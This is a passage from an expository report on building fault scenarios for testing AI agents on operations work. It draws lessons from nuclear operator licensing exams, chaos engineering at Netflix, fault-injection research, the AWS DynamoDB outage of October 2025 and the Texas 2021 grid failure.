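That approach centred on single failures and on large pipe breaks, which automatic equipment would handle. In *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), the NRC told plant owners to redo their accident analyses to include operator errors and multiple failures, such as losing both the main and the backup feedwater. The owners then had to rewrite their emergency procedures to match.

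No analyst can list every combination, so the procedures also changed. The old event-based procedures required operators to decide which accident they were facing and open the instructions for it. Symptom-based procedures start from the instrument readings and a short list of functions to maintain, such as cooling the core. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have inferred from the pressure and temperature together that the water was boiling. A symptom-based rule would have required them to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point, whether or not anyone had found the leak.

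### Building a scenario

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) governs the examination. The current version, Revision 12, applies to examinations from 17 March 2022. Besides a written test and a set of individual tasks, applicants work through scenarios on a control room simulator, usually as a crew of two operators and a supervisor.

The scenario writer first chooses the starting conditions. Some equipment may be out for maintenance and some alarms may not work, which may or may not matter later. The writer then sets out the events, with the symptoms the crew will see and the actions expected of each member for each event. The writer also chooses an end point and runs the whole scenario on the simulator to check that it works. A scenario typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes.

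The NRC sets these targets for each one:

| Feature of the scenario | Target |
|---|---|
| Abnormal events | 2–4 |
| Major transients, such as a broken cooling pipe, that set off automatic protection | 1–2 |
| Emergency procedures that require substantial action | 1–2 |
| Instrument or component failures after emergency procedures begin | 1–2 |
| Critical tasks chosen in advance | at least 2 |

Only the minimum of two critical tasks is absolute. An older NRC checklist also set a target of five to eight malfunctions in total, but a later form from before Revision 12 omits it. Over the whole test, each applicant for an ordinary operator's licence must deal with at least four instrument or component failures and two major transients, and must take manual control at least once after an automatic function fails. A failure counts towards these minimums only if the applicant must respond to it in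 a way an examiner can see.

In judging difficulty, however, the NRC considers the amount of analysis and the number of necessary actions more important than the number of malfunctions, and it warns that a string of unrelated malfunctions is generally less challenging. A failure during the emergency should change what the crew has to do. For example, losing a high-pressure pump changes the strategy if a pipe break is small and that pump is the only one available, but makes no difference if the break is large.

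In another of the NRC's examples, an early fault returns. Backup feedwater pump B shuts itself down during a routine test, and the crew abandons the test. Later, in the emergency, pump A shuts down in the same way, and the crew has to reset B by hand and use it. The two shutdowns count as separate events because they call for different actions.

Combinations of malfunctions also have to be believable. Pumps and valves fail every year, sometimes several at once, but pipes seldom break together. An exam writer who wants several broken pipes therefore needs a common cause, such as an earthquake. The NRC advises writers to trigger malfunctions based on the plant's state or the crew's actions rather than a fixed timetable, which is often less valid.

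### Tasks that the crew must get right

A critical task is one that operators must perform correctly to keep the plant and the public safe. It needs a cue for the crew to act, feedback on whether the action is working, a way to succeed, and a measurable limit beyond which the crew has failed.

The limit is often the hardest part to write. "If pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" sets no lower limit, so an operator who waited until the pressure was zero would still have complied. The NRC prefers limits based on the state of the plant, such as the point at which a safety function is lost. For example, a *Form 3.3-1 Scenario Outline* for the Salem plant in New Jersey requires the crew, after a loss of all AC power, to get 220,000 pounds of backup feedwater an hour flowing before the steam generators boil dry. The form defines this as a level reading of 11% or less.

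Examiners also add a critical task after the scenario if an applicant's mistake endangers the plant, and they mark the applicant on it even if the crew later recovers.

Applicants start with three points on each rating factor, such as operating the controls accurately. They lose one point for an ordinary deficiency, two for a significant one and three for a critical one, with more lenient deductions for poor communication. A significant deficiency might be an unplanned power change of more than 10%. The examiners combine the factors into a weighted grade for each area of competence, and the grade normally has to be above 1.8. One critical deficiency therefore fails an applicant if the factor has a weight of 0.4 or more, since full marks on the rest give at most 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. An applicant with two critical deficiencies fails whatever the grades. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training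 on Changes* (2021) lists the rule on two critical deficiencies as new, along with the category of significant deficiencies. The rule limits the averaging that the Kemeny Commission had criticised.

The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) shows that even careful test writers can get critical tasks wrong. Reviewers audited 14 tests and found two critical tasks that nobody could fail. One required the crew to act before completing a certain step of the procedure, but the scenario prevented them from completing that step until they had acted. Three of the tests also had time limits with no evident basis. Anderson (2026), in *Operator Licensing Program Office Update*, lists both problems among the areas for improvement. The NRC's review of Revision 12 continues through 2027, and the agency is also revising the underlying regulation on operators' licences (NRC, 2026).

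According to the review, 99.7% of applicants pass the operating test, which includes the simulator, and examiners recorded only 11 critical deficiencies in 75 tests. Plants train applicants for a long time and give them a practice examination first, so the pass rate reflects their preparation as well as the difficulty of the test. Such a high rate may be fine for a licence, which only has to keep out people who are not competent, but a test meant to compare AI agents would be of little use if nearly all of them passed.

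### What carries over to AI agents

The critical task carries over most directly to testing AI agents. For example, a tester can require an agent to divert traffic before a database runs out of space, and check in a trial run that it is possible both to meet the time limit and to miss it. Faults that change the correct response to earlier faults also carry over, as does marking the damage an agent does along the way.

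The NRC's rule on corrected mistakes is also worth copying. If a colleague stops an applicant from making an error, the examiners still mark the applicant on what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, an AI agent that proposes a disastrous command has shown a weakness, even if a human reviewer stops it and the service stays up.

Other parts depend on how nuclear crews work. All members of a crew use the same written procedures, so an examiner knows in advance which actions to expect. Cloud engineers have written procedures for some faults, but often several repairs would work, and a grader that accepts only one will mark the others wrong. An examiner watches each applicant, takes notes and asks follow-up questions. The questions matter because an applicant can do the right thing for the wrong reason. A tester can save every command an agent gives, which is a fuller record than an examiner's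 notes, but still has to work out why the agent gave each one.

People also see very few scenarios. A whole test usually has three to five, and an applicant may take part in only two or three. If an applicant would mishandle one combination of malfunctions in five, three randomly chosen scenarios would miss that weakness about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Examiners can rely partly on the applicant's training record. A new AI model has no comparable record, but a tester can run an agent on hundreds of scenarios and repeat each one.

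The examination also leaves out events that completely mask the symptoms of others, though real faults do this and agents will meet them. The NRC tells exam writers to avoid such events because the crew might overlook the hidden fault, and the examiners would then learn nothing about how the crew handles it. Avoiding them is fair to an operator whose job depends on the result, but that reason doesn't apply to testing agents.

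### Does practice teach only the examination?

Applicants who know that every scenario has a major transient followed by another failure can prepare for that pattern. They may learn to expect the second failure and still not know what to do when a real accident takes a different form. The NRC tries to keep applicants from learning the exact scenarios in advance. Every scenario must be new or substantially changed, with at least two events that did not appear in the plant's last two examinations. Crews that take the same scenario on the same day must be kept apart. But the target numbers are public, and the NRC notes that operators in an examination expect something to happen.

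Symptom-based procedures make the exact combination of faults less important. A crew that keeps checking whether the core is cool, and acts on what it finds, does not need to have seen that combination before. Practising on varied combinations therefore teaches a method that should also work on new ones.

This is a good answer if the readings are accurate and the list of essential functions is complete. At Browns Ferry, the fire made the panel indications meaningless, and no procedure can work from false symptoms. Scenarios should therefore include misleading instruments, and crews need a second way to check any reading that matters.

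An AI agent could work similarly on a cloud service. Before it knew what had broken, it could divert traffic or shed load to protect a few functions, such as keeping customers' data intact and completing their orders. It would still have to find the faults to repair them permanently, but a test that grades only the diagnosis would give it no credit for keeping the service running in the meantime.

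## Chaos engineering: from stopping one server to searching for bad combinations, 2010 to 2025

Reactor operators can practise on a simulator that behaves much like their plant, but large online services have nothing comparable. Netflix could not reproduce its whole video service in a test environment, and its engineers changed the software or its settings hundreds of times a day. Companies in this position began to practise by deliberately breaking parts of the running service, which became known as chaos engineering.

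### From fire drills to a missing region

In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, an engineer at Amazon who had trained as a firefighter, started a programme of exercises called GameDay. Staff knew months ahead that they would lose a data centre, but not which one or exactly when. The organisers then cut the power to a real building and left them to follow their usual procedures.

Google ran similar exercises lasting three to four days. In one, the organisers shut down a building that turned out to house the paging system. Pages piled up unsent, and when the test ended, engineers received thousands at once and could not tell real pages from those caused by the exercise. Google also tested its staff, for example by putting a whole team out of contact for 72 hours so that others had to manage without it.

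An exercise on this scale takes months to prepare, but around 2010 Netflix automated a much smaller one. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down virtual machines chosen at random from those running the service. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), it runs only in office hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a machine, because Chaos Monkey would eventually shut one down.

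Netflix then began testing larger losses. Amazon divides each region of its cloud into availability zones, which are data centres meant to be isolated from one another. Chaos Gorilla removes a zone, either by shutting down all of Netflix's machines there or by cutting them off from the other zones while they keep running. Latency Monkey only slows replies, because a slow machine is harder to detect than one that has stopped. Chaos Kong simulates the loss of a whole region. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects customers to other regions and watches what happens. The drill is easier than a real loss because the region still works, and engineers can send customers back if something goes wrong.

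On 20 September 2015, an outage in Amazon's US-East region disrupted many companies. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) reports that several well-known companies lost hours of operation while Netflix lost a few minutes, and credits the drills. Netflix also ran its system across several regions, which would have helped any company, but spare regions are useful only if the switch to them works, and Netflix had rehearsed that switch.

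### How to run an experiment

Basiri and colleagues describe chaos engineering as experimentation, with a hypothesis and a control group. Experimenters first define the system's steady state, a measurable output that shows whether it is serving customers normally. Netflix uses the number of people who start a video each second, which follows a regular daily pattern. A shop could count completed purchases. Processor load would be a poor choice because it can rise without any customer noticing.

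The hypothesis is that the steady state will continue despite a particular fault. For example, Netflix has a bookmark service that records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the app should start the video from the beginning, and just as many people should be able to watch. To test this, engineers divide a small percentage of users into two groups and make every bookmark request fail for one of them. If fewer people start videos in that group than in the other, the engineers have found a weakness. The other group serves as a control because the number of video starts also changes for other reasons, such as the time of day.

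The experiment also needs a limit on damage and a rule for stopping. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Colyer, 2019) describes the rules of ChAP, a later Netflix platform. Experiments running at the same time may together affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region, and ChAP stops an experiment immediately if it harms customers too much. Engineers may also stop an experiment early when internal measurements look bad, even if people are still starting videos as usual.

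Practitioners quoted in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) say that engineers can learn how a service behaves in a failure only by testing the live system. Basiri and colleagues agree, partly because simulated customers never behave quite like real ones. But a live experiment has to stay small, so it can miss failures that appear only when the whole system is under stress.

Language models can now do some of the preparation. In *ChaosEater* (2025), a model proposes steady states and hypotheses for a service. Its instructions require each steady state to describe a single component, for example by the number of running copies of one program. This makes the results easy to check but is nearly the opposite of Netflix's approach. Two components can each stay within their limits while customers get no service, so a test of compound failures also needs to measure what reaches the customer.

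### Too many combinations

A service with 100 possible faults needs 100 experiments to try each one alone. The number of ways to choose k faults from n is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!),

which gives 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples for n = 100. If each experiment takes ten minutes, the single faults take less than a day, the pairs about five weeks and the triples about three years. The sets of four would take 75 years. Counting sets of every size gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. These figures ignore timing. If it matters which fault comes first, there are twice as many pairs and six times as many triples.

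Choosing combinations at random wastes most of the experiments on combinations that cannot hurt customers or that repeat an earlier result. The usual alternative is to have an expert choose them. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon describe how a chaos engineer interviews the teams behind each service, studies records of how requests travel between services, and works out where the backups look weak. To show how much depends on the expert, they point to Jepsen, a respected database testing tool that anyone can use. As far as they knew, its inventor, Kyle Kingsbury, had found every bug reported with it. The expert's knowledge also goes out of date whenever the service changes.

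### Working back from success

In 2015 Peter Alvaro and colleagues published lineage-driven fault injection, a method that automates the expert's reasoning. The lineage of a result is the record of every step and message that contributed to it. The method starts with a successful run and identifies which faults could have prevented its result.

In *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, Alvaro and Andrus describe a system that stores a piece of data, such as an order, on two servers, A and B. The system sends the order in two messages, M1 and M2, and each message goes to both servers. The order is safe if at least one copy arrives and survives. The lineage of a successful run contains four routes to that result: M1 to A, M2 to A, M1 to B and M2 to B.

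To lose the order, a tester has to break all four routes. Let each letter now stand for a fault, so that A means "server A crashes" and M1 means "the first message is lost". The condition for losing the order is

(A or M1) and (A or M2) and (B or M1) and (B or M2).

A standard program called a SAT solver finds the sets of faults that make such a formula true. The smallest sets here are {A, B} and {M1, M2}. Losing A and M1 is not enough, because M2 still reaches B. Of the 15 possible combinations of the four faults, eight cannot cause the order to be lost and five add faults to one of the two pairs, which leaves two experiments to run.

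The tester must also limit the faults, for example by allowing at most one server to crash. This rules out {A, B} and leaves {M1, M2}. The tester then runs the system again with both messages lost. If the order disappears, the tester has found a bug and has a record of how it happened. But the system may get no reply and send a third message, which it had not needed in the first run. The method then adds the two new routes to the formula and next tries {M1, M2, M3}. It continues until it finds a bug or runs out of sets within the limits. If it runs out, no combination of faults within those limits can lose the order, at least for that input and length of run.

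The prototype, Molly, worked on simulated programs written in a special research language. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Colyer, 2015) reports that it found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems and cleared the other seven for runs up to a limited length. One broken program used a well-known broadcast method in which every computer passes on each new message it receives. The method is correct if computers may crash but messages always arrive, and it failed when Molly dropped messages. A safeguard proved correct can still fail in a system that breaks the proof's assumptions.

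Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, describe how they adapted the method for Netflix. Rewriting Netflix's software in a research language was impractical, so they used its existing records of which services handled each request. These records don't show backups that weren't used, so the method had to discover them by experiment. In one case, it caused a failure in a cache that stored each customer's list of films. The customer still got a list, because other services rebuilt it from scratch. After that, the method tried faults in that cache only in combination with a fault in one of the services that had replaced it.

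The researchers also had to define success. Netflix's servers sometimes reported success when the customer saw an error, so the researchers used reports from customers' own devices. Some of the injected faults stopped those reports, so the researchers treated a missing report as a failure and investigated it. This is a sensible rule for any grader whose evidence comes from the system under test.

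They applied the method to the request that loads the Netflix app and its first list of videos. This request involves dozens of services and hundreds of possible points of failure, and testing every combination would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The method covered the combinations with just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required a combination of faults.

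A "covered" result depends on an accurate model of the service, and Netflix's records were less detailed than Molly's. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they did not compare them with a random search of the same length on the live service. The method also searches for sets of faults and mostly doesn't account for their order and timing. Alvaro and Andrus list exploring timing as future work, along with finding better ways to decide which experiments to run first.

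### How many conditions does a serious failure need?

If most serious failures need only two or three conditions, testers can ignore nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures reported by users of five widely used data storage and processing systems, all built to tolerate the loss of a component. Three or fewer computers were enough to reproduce almost all of the failures, although the systems normally run on far more. Most of the failures still required an unusual sequence of several events with particular inputs.

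Yuan and colleagues also found that 92% of the catastrophic failures resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Such a failure has at least two causes, the initial error and a latent defect in the code that handles it. The defect is already in the system, so a tester has to inject only the error. This is a good argument for single-fault injection, and it helps explain why a tool as crude as Chaos Monkey was useful.

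Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software. In a NASA database application, a single input value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Combinations of at most two values accounted for 93%, and at most three for 98%. In the other kinds of software they studied, no failure needed more than four to six. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) conclude in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if no failure needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n is as good as testing everything.

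Software testers can check every pair of settings with few tests because each test covers many pairs at once. A program with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, but six well-chosen ones include every combination of values for every pair of settings. This method doesn't work for fault injection, because each of the six tests would typically switch on about half of the faults, and a service with five of its ten components broken will probably fail even if no pair of those faults would cause a failure by itself. The tester would learn very little from that, so each pair of faults more or less needs its own experiment.

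Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Yuan and colleagues found that distributed systems often do depend on such sequences. Both studies still support starting with small combinations, but a test of two faults also has to vary their order and timing.

Google's records of its own storage servers seem to be evidence against this. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) covers a year of failures in Google's main storage infrastructure. According to Loughran's summary in *Reading* (2011), servers did not fail independently. Most correlated failures stayed within one rack, a cabinet of servers that share a network switch and a power supply. Planned work, such as operating system upgrades, also caused a large share of outages. A test limited to two or three failed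 servers would therefore miss a common kind of real failure.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Yuan and colleagues studied what it takes to cause a failure, while Ford and colleagues studied how many servers fail together. If 100 servers stand in five racks of 20, one broken rack switch takes out 20 servers at once. A tester who treats each server as a separate fault has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 and will almost certainly never try the right one. A tester who also lists the racks adds only five single faults. Testing small combinations of faults can be enough if the list of faults includes the shared causes: racks, power lines, software updates and maintenance jobs.

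The list will never be complete. Perspectives' *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a commentary on the Google study, points out that records of past failures help engineers understand common correlated failures, but not those too rare to appear in the records.

### Why removing the trigger may not help

All these methods inject faults and check whether the system copes. In a metastable failure, the system does not recover even after the fault has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, gave engineers a common framework for such cases, based on examples from Facebook. The cause is often a feature added to improve efficiency or reliability. Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought the paper overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of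 similar effects.

A second example of a retry storm shows how far the load has to fall before a service recovers. Suppose a shop's server can process 1,000 requests a second and customers send 600 a second. Requests wait in a queue with room for 5,000, and the server takes the oldest first. If a customer's app gets no answer within two seconds, it gives up on that request and sends a new copy, up to three times.

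A network fault now stops the server for ten seconds, long enough for the queue to fill. When the network recovers, a request that enters the full queue waits five seconds, so every customer sends four requests instead of one. The load is 2,400 requests a second, and the queue stays full.

Before the fault, the server easily handled 600 customers a second. Now it can recover only if that number falls below 250, because 250 customers sending four requests each reach its limit of 1,000 requests a second. Limiting the app to one retry would still leave 1,200 requests a second, which is too many. With no retries, the load returns to 600 and the queue shrinks by 400 requests a second. After seven and a half seconds, it is short enough for answers to arrive in time. The shop could also have prevented the problem with a shorter queue. If the queue holds only 1,500 requests and the server can reject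 the rest with little work, it answers every request it accepts within 1.5 seconds and never works on one that the app has abandoned.

A chaos experiment could easily miss this. At night, with 200 customers a second, the same ten-second fault does no lasting damage, because even at four requests per customer, the server receives only 800 a second. A small experiment during the day would miss it too. If the shop followed Netflix's 5% limit and blocked answers to one customer in 20, the affected customers would send 120 requests a second and the others 570. The total of 690 is well below the server's limit, so the rule that protects customers from the experiment also prevents the overload.

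Researchers have therefore turned to models. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model for the same purpose. *CSnake* (2026) injects single faults in separate tests and then links the results. If fault X causes Y in one test and Y causes X in another, the two may form a self-sustaining loop that neither test showed in full. Such a loop is only a prediction until someone reproduces it in one system. Agent testers have since taken up the problem, and SREGym includes metastable failures among its scenarios.

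### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A year to the day before the power failure in London, Amazon had an outage that began with a software defect and lasted more than 14 hours, mostly because recovery went wrong. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes it in detail. DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on, and it was also central to the 2015 outage that Netflix survived.

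Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran the copies independently in three availability zones so that the system would keep working if one was lost.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then became unusually slow, for reasons that AWS does not give. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest one and began deleting old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that plan because it was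 so old, which removed DynamoDB's addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, already 20 October in Virginia.

The system ran three Enactors for reliability, but this race could not have happened with only one. The deletion also left the system in a state that blocked all three from repairing the damage. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

Recovery then stalled in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A program called DWFM manages the physical servers underneath, and it must check each one every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48. Existing virtual machines kept running, but a server without a lease could not start new ones. When DynamoDB returned, DWFM tried to renew the leases on all the servers at once. There were so many that attempts timed out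 before DWFM could finish them and went back into the queue, so it made no progress, much like the shop's server with its abandoned orders.

AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers restricted incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the DWFM machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 all the leases were back. New virtual machines could start again, but a backlog had built up in the system that connects them to the network, and many started without a working connection.

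This also caused another safeguard to remove healthy machines from service. Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, test those machines and stop using any that fail. They were testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed one test and passed the next. The constant changes overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays set off an automatic switch that took whole zones out of use for some customers. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the switch off, and the healthy machines came back into service. The correct repair was to disable a safeguard, which an engineer or an AI agent would normally have good reason to avoid.

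AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after engineers repaired the original fault. An agent that restored the addresses, saw DynamoDB working and closed the incident at 2:25 a.m. would have passed a test that checked only DynamoDB. A scenario based on this outage has to continue after the first repair and include enough load to stall the recovery.

Alvaro and Tymon suggest that testers could find most bugs in fault handling by injecting only delay between components. One slow Enactor was enough to start this outage, although the delay had to be long and end at exactly the wrong moment. But delay doesn't explain another part of the outage. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate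 customers for almost three hours.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and a way to throttle incoming work based on queue length. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, and it is adding tests that exercise DWFM's recovery process.

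## One cause across a whole grid: Texas 2021 and Iberia 2025

Amazon's engineers could hold back incoming work while their queues emptied, but grid operators have no such queue because power plants must generate electricity as customers use it. If many plants fail together, operators have to find other supplies within minutes or disconnect customers.

In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas disabled power plants and raised demand at the same time. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in about 90 seconds, though there was no storm. The voltage rose, plants disconnected, and the disconnections raised the voltage further.

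### One cold spell, many kinds of failure

The grid that serves most of Texas, run by a company called ERCOT, can import at most 1,220 megawatts (MW) from neighbouring grids, roughly the output of one large nuclear unit. The fullest account of the 2021 outages is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC). Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states broke down, lost part of their output or failed to start, a total of 4,124 times.

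| Cause | Share of the 4,124 outages |
|---|---|
| Frozen equipment | 44.2% |
| Fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas | 31.4% |
| Mechanical or electrical trouble | 21.1% |
| Everything else | about 3% |

The cold probably also contributed to the mechanical and electrical problems, since they became more common as temperatures fell. The affected units included every main type of plant: 58% burned gas, 27% were wind farms, 6% burned coal, and the rest included solar plants and a few nuclear units.

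Many plants shut down because of false readings. Plants measure pressure and water level through thin, water-filled pipes, and if the water freezes, the instruments send false readings to the control system. One coal unit shut down at 577 MW because an instrument wrongly showed too much water in its boiler. Another, of 650 MW, shut down when two of its three furnace flow instruments froze.

In 81% of the freezing cases, the air was warmer than the minimum temperature the owner said the unit was designed for. These were latent defects, and a similar cold spell in 2011 had exposed many of them. FERC and NERC questioned plant owners in the areas where freezing was the main cause, and more than 40% of those owners had not adopted specific recommendations made after 2011.

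The same cold reduced the gas supply. Gas wells also produce water, which froze and blocked them, and icy roads kept crews from reaching the sites. At its lowest, gas production in Texas was 70.1% below the January average. Meanwhile people turned up their heating, and on the evening of 14 February electricity demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generating capacity was unavailable, nearly half that record.

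### Four minutes and 37 seconds

American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles of alternating current a second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage a turbine, so many plants disconnect automatically if the frequency stays low. In Texas, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

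Grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. ERCOT went further and kept 2,300 MW in reserve, enough to cover the loss of its two largest units at once. But in the three hours after 10 p.m. on 14 February, about 6,000 MW of additional generation failed. ERCOT first paid large customers to use less power, then began ordering local electricity companies to disconnect customers.

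| Time, 15 February | What happened | Total disconnection ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | First order | 1,000 MW |
| 1:26 a.m. | Frequency back at 60 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | Second order, as more plants fail | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | Third order | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | Frequency below 59.4 Hz; nine-minute timers start | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 a.m. | Lowest frequency, 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW |
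| 1:55 a.m. | Fourth order; frequency back above 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Fifth order | 10,500 MW |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds, leaving four minutes and 37 seconds on the timers. Within six minutes, the first order had matched demand to the plants still running and seemed to have worked, but those plants kept failing.

The grid also became more fragile as its reserves ran out. At 1:18 a.m. it lost a small unit producing 133 MW, and two minutes later it lost an even smaller one. Per megawatt lost, the frequency fell about 1.7 times as fast after the second loss. A test that removes the same unit from a healthy grid would not show this faster drop.

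ERCOT's operators could see the frequency, but their figure for remaining reserves was less reliable, because some companies were slow to update the numbers they reported.

The disconnections reached 20,000 MW that evening and continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

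### Cutting demand can also cut supply

Gas wells, processing plants and many pipeline pumps run on electricity. Local electricity companies had lists of customers to protect, such as hospitals, but most of the gas sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on them. Disconnecting customers to save the grid therefore cut power to some of the sites that supplied its power plants with fuel.

A little arithmetic shows how such a loop behaves. Suppose that every megawatt of demand an operator disconnects eventually costs *g* megawatts of generation through lost gas. To close a gap of 1,000 MW, the operator cuts 1,000 MW, then another 1,000*g* to replace the lost generation, then 1,000*g*², and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total is

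1,000 / (1 − *g*) MW.

With *g* = 0.2 the operator has to cut 1,250 MW, and with *g* = 0.5, 2,000 MW. If *g* is 1 or more, cutting never closes the gap. But *g* varies greatly between circuits. It is zero for an ordinary residential street and 40 for a 5 MW circuit that runs a gas plant supplying 200 MW of generation. The operator can therefore cut the same total with far less damage by choosing different circuits.

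Nobody knows *g* for Texas as a whole. FERC and NERC give two figures, 21.5% and 23.5%, for the share of the fall in gas production due to lost power. Both figures include outages from power lines that the weather brought down, and FERC and NERC could not separate out the effect of deliberate disconnections. The loop did not start the crisis, since 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems already had them before the first disconnection. It probably made the shortage worse and recovery harder.

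This makes Texas a hard decision problem. Refusing to disconnect anyone would have risked a statewide blackout, and FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to cut customers off. The frequency responded within minutes, but the harm could take much longer to appear because pipelines store some gas, so an operator who looked only at the frequency would have seen a complete success.

The knowledge needed to avoid the harm was split among several organisations. ERCOT decided how much power to cut, local electricity companies chose which circuits to cut, and gas companies knew which gas sites mattered. Texas had a form for requesting protected status, but it excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from using it. In the neighbouring grid to the north, run by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), two local electricity companies contacted gas operators during the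 emergency and either left the gas sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators.

The disconnections weakened a second safeguard. ERCOT's local companies have to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic disconnection, which begins if the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, only 0.004 Hz below the lowest point that night. The cuts were so large and lasted so long that the companies had to disconnect some of the reserved circuits, leaving fewer to shut off if the frequency dropped again.

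### Planning as if plants failed independently

Planners decide years ahead how much generating capacity a grid needs by estimating the highest demand and adding a reserve margin for plants that will be out of service. ERCOT's forecast for a severe winter was 14.3% below actual demand because its records contained many mild winters and few cold ones. It expected about 7,070 MW from wind at the winter peak, but wind supplied an average of 3,100 MW during the three worst days and at one point only about 500 MW. Planners also counted gas plants at full capacity even if the plants had no guaranteed gas supply. SPP expected 29,965 MW from its gas plants, but at the worst point fuel problems made more than half of that unavailable.

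Each of these errors is serious alone, and the same weather makes all of them more likely. Most planning models, however, assumed that plants fail independently and are as likely to fail on a freezing night as on a mild one. Before the Texas crisis, *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt, 2019) had shown that this was wrong.

In one test, the researchers shuffled blocks of time separately in each generator's failure record, according to slides on the research published by the National Academies. This kept each generator's own pattern of failures but removed any link between generators. They did this 1,000 times to estimate how many simultaneous failures chance alone would produce, then compared the result with the real records. Correlated failures appeared in most North American regions even with only four years of data. The researchers also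 repeated the test without Hurricane Sandy and the severe cold of January 2014, to check whether those two events accounted for all of the correlation.

In the model of Murphy and colleagues, the chance that a working plant fails and the chance that a broken one returns both depend on outside conditions, such as temperature and total demand. Call these chances *p* and *r* for any given hour. In the long run, the plant is out of action for a fraction

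*p* / (*p* + *r*)

of the time. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *r* is 19 in 1,000, the plant is out 5% of the time. Suppose that severe cold triples *p* to 3 in 1,000 and slows repairs so that *r* falls to 7 in 1,000. If the cold lasts long enough, the fraction rises to 30%.

If a grid has 100 such plants and cold raises their outage rate to 30% on one day in 1,000, the average rate over all days is still almost exactly 5%. A planner who uses that average and assumes that outages are independent will expect 20 or more plants to be out together about once in 24,000 years. With the weather included, it happens on nearly every cold day, or about once in three years. Eckhardt and Lee made the same argument about programs, with difficult inputs in place of cold days. The beta-factor model for nuclear pumps can add a fixed share of common failures, but that share does not grow as the temperature drops.

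Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020), in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, applied the idea to PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States. PJM had bought enough capacity for a 26.6% reserve margin in 2018–19. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, buying different amounts for different months or seasons could reduce the margin to 22.9%, a benefit of $315 million a year. Knowing when plants are likely to fail can therefore save money as well as prevent blackouts. But the researchers said that long spells of extreme weather needed more study. Texas had such a spell, and the result does not show that PJM could get through one with the lower margin.

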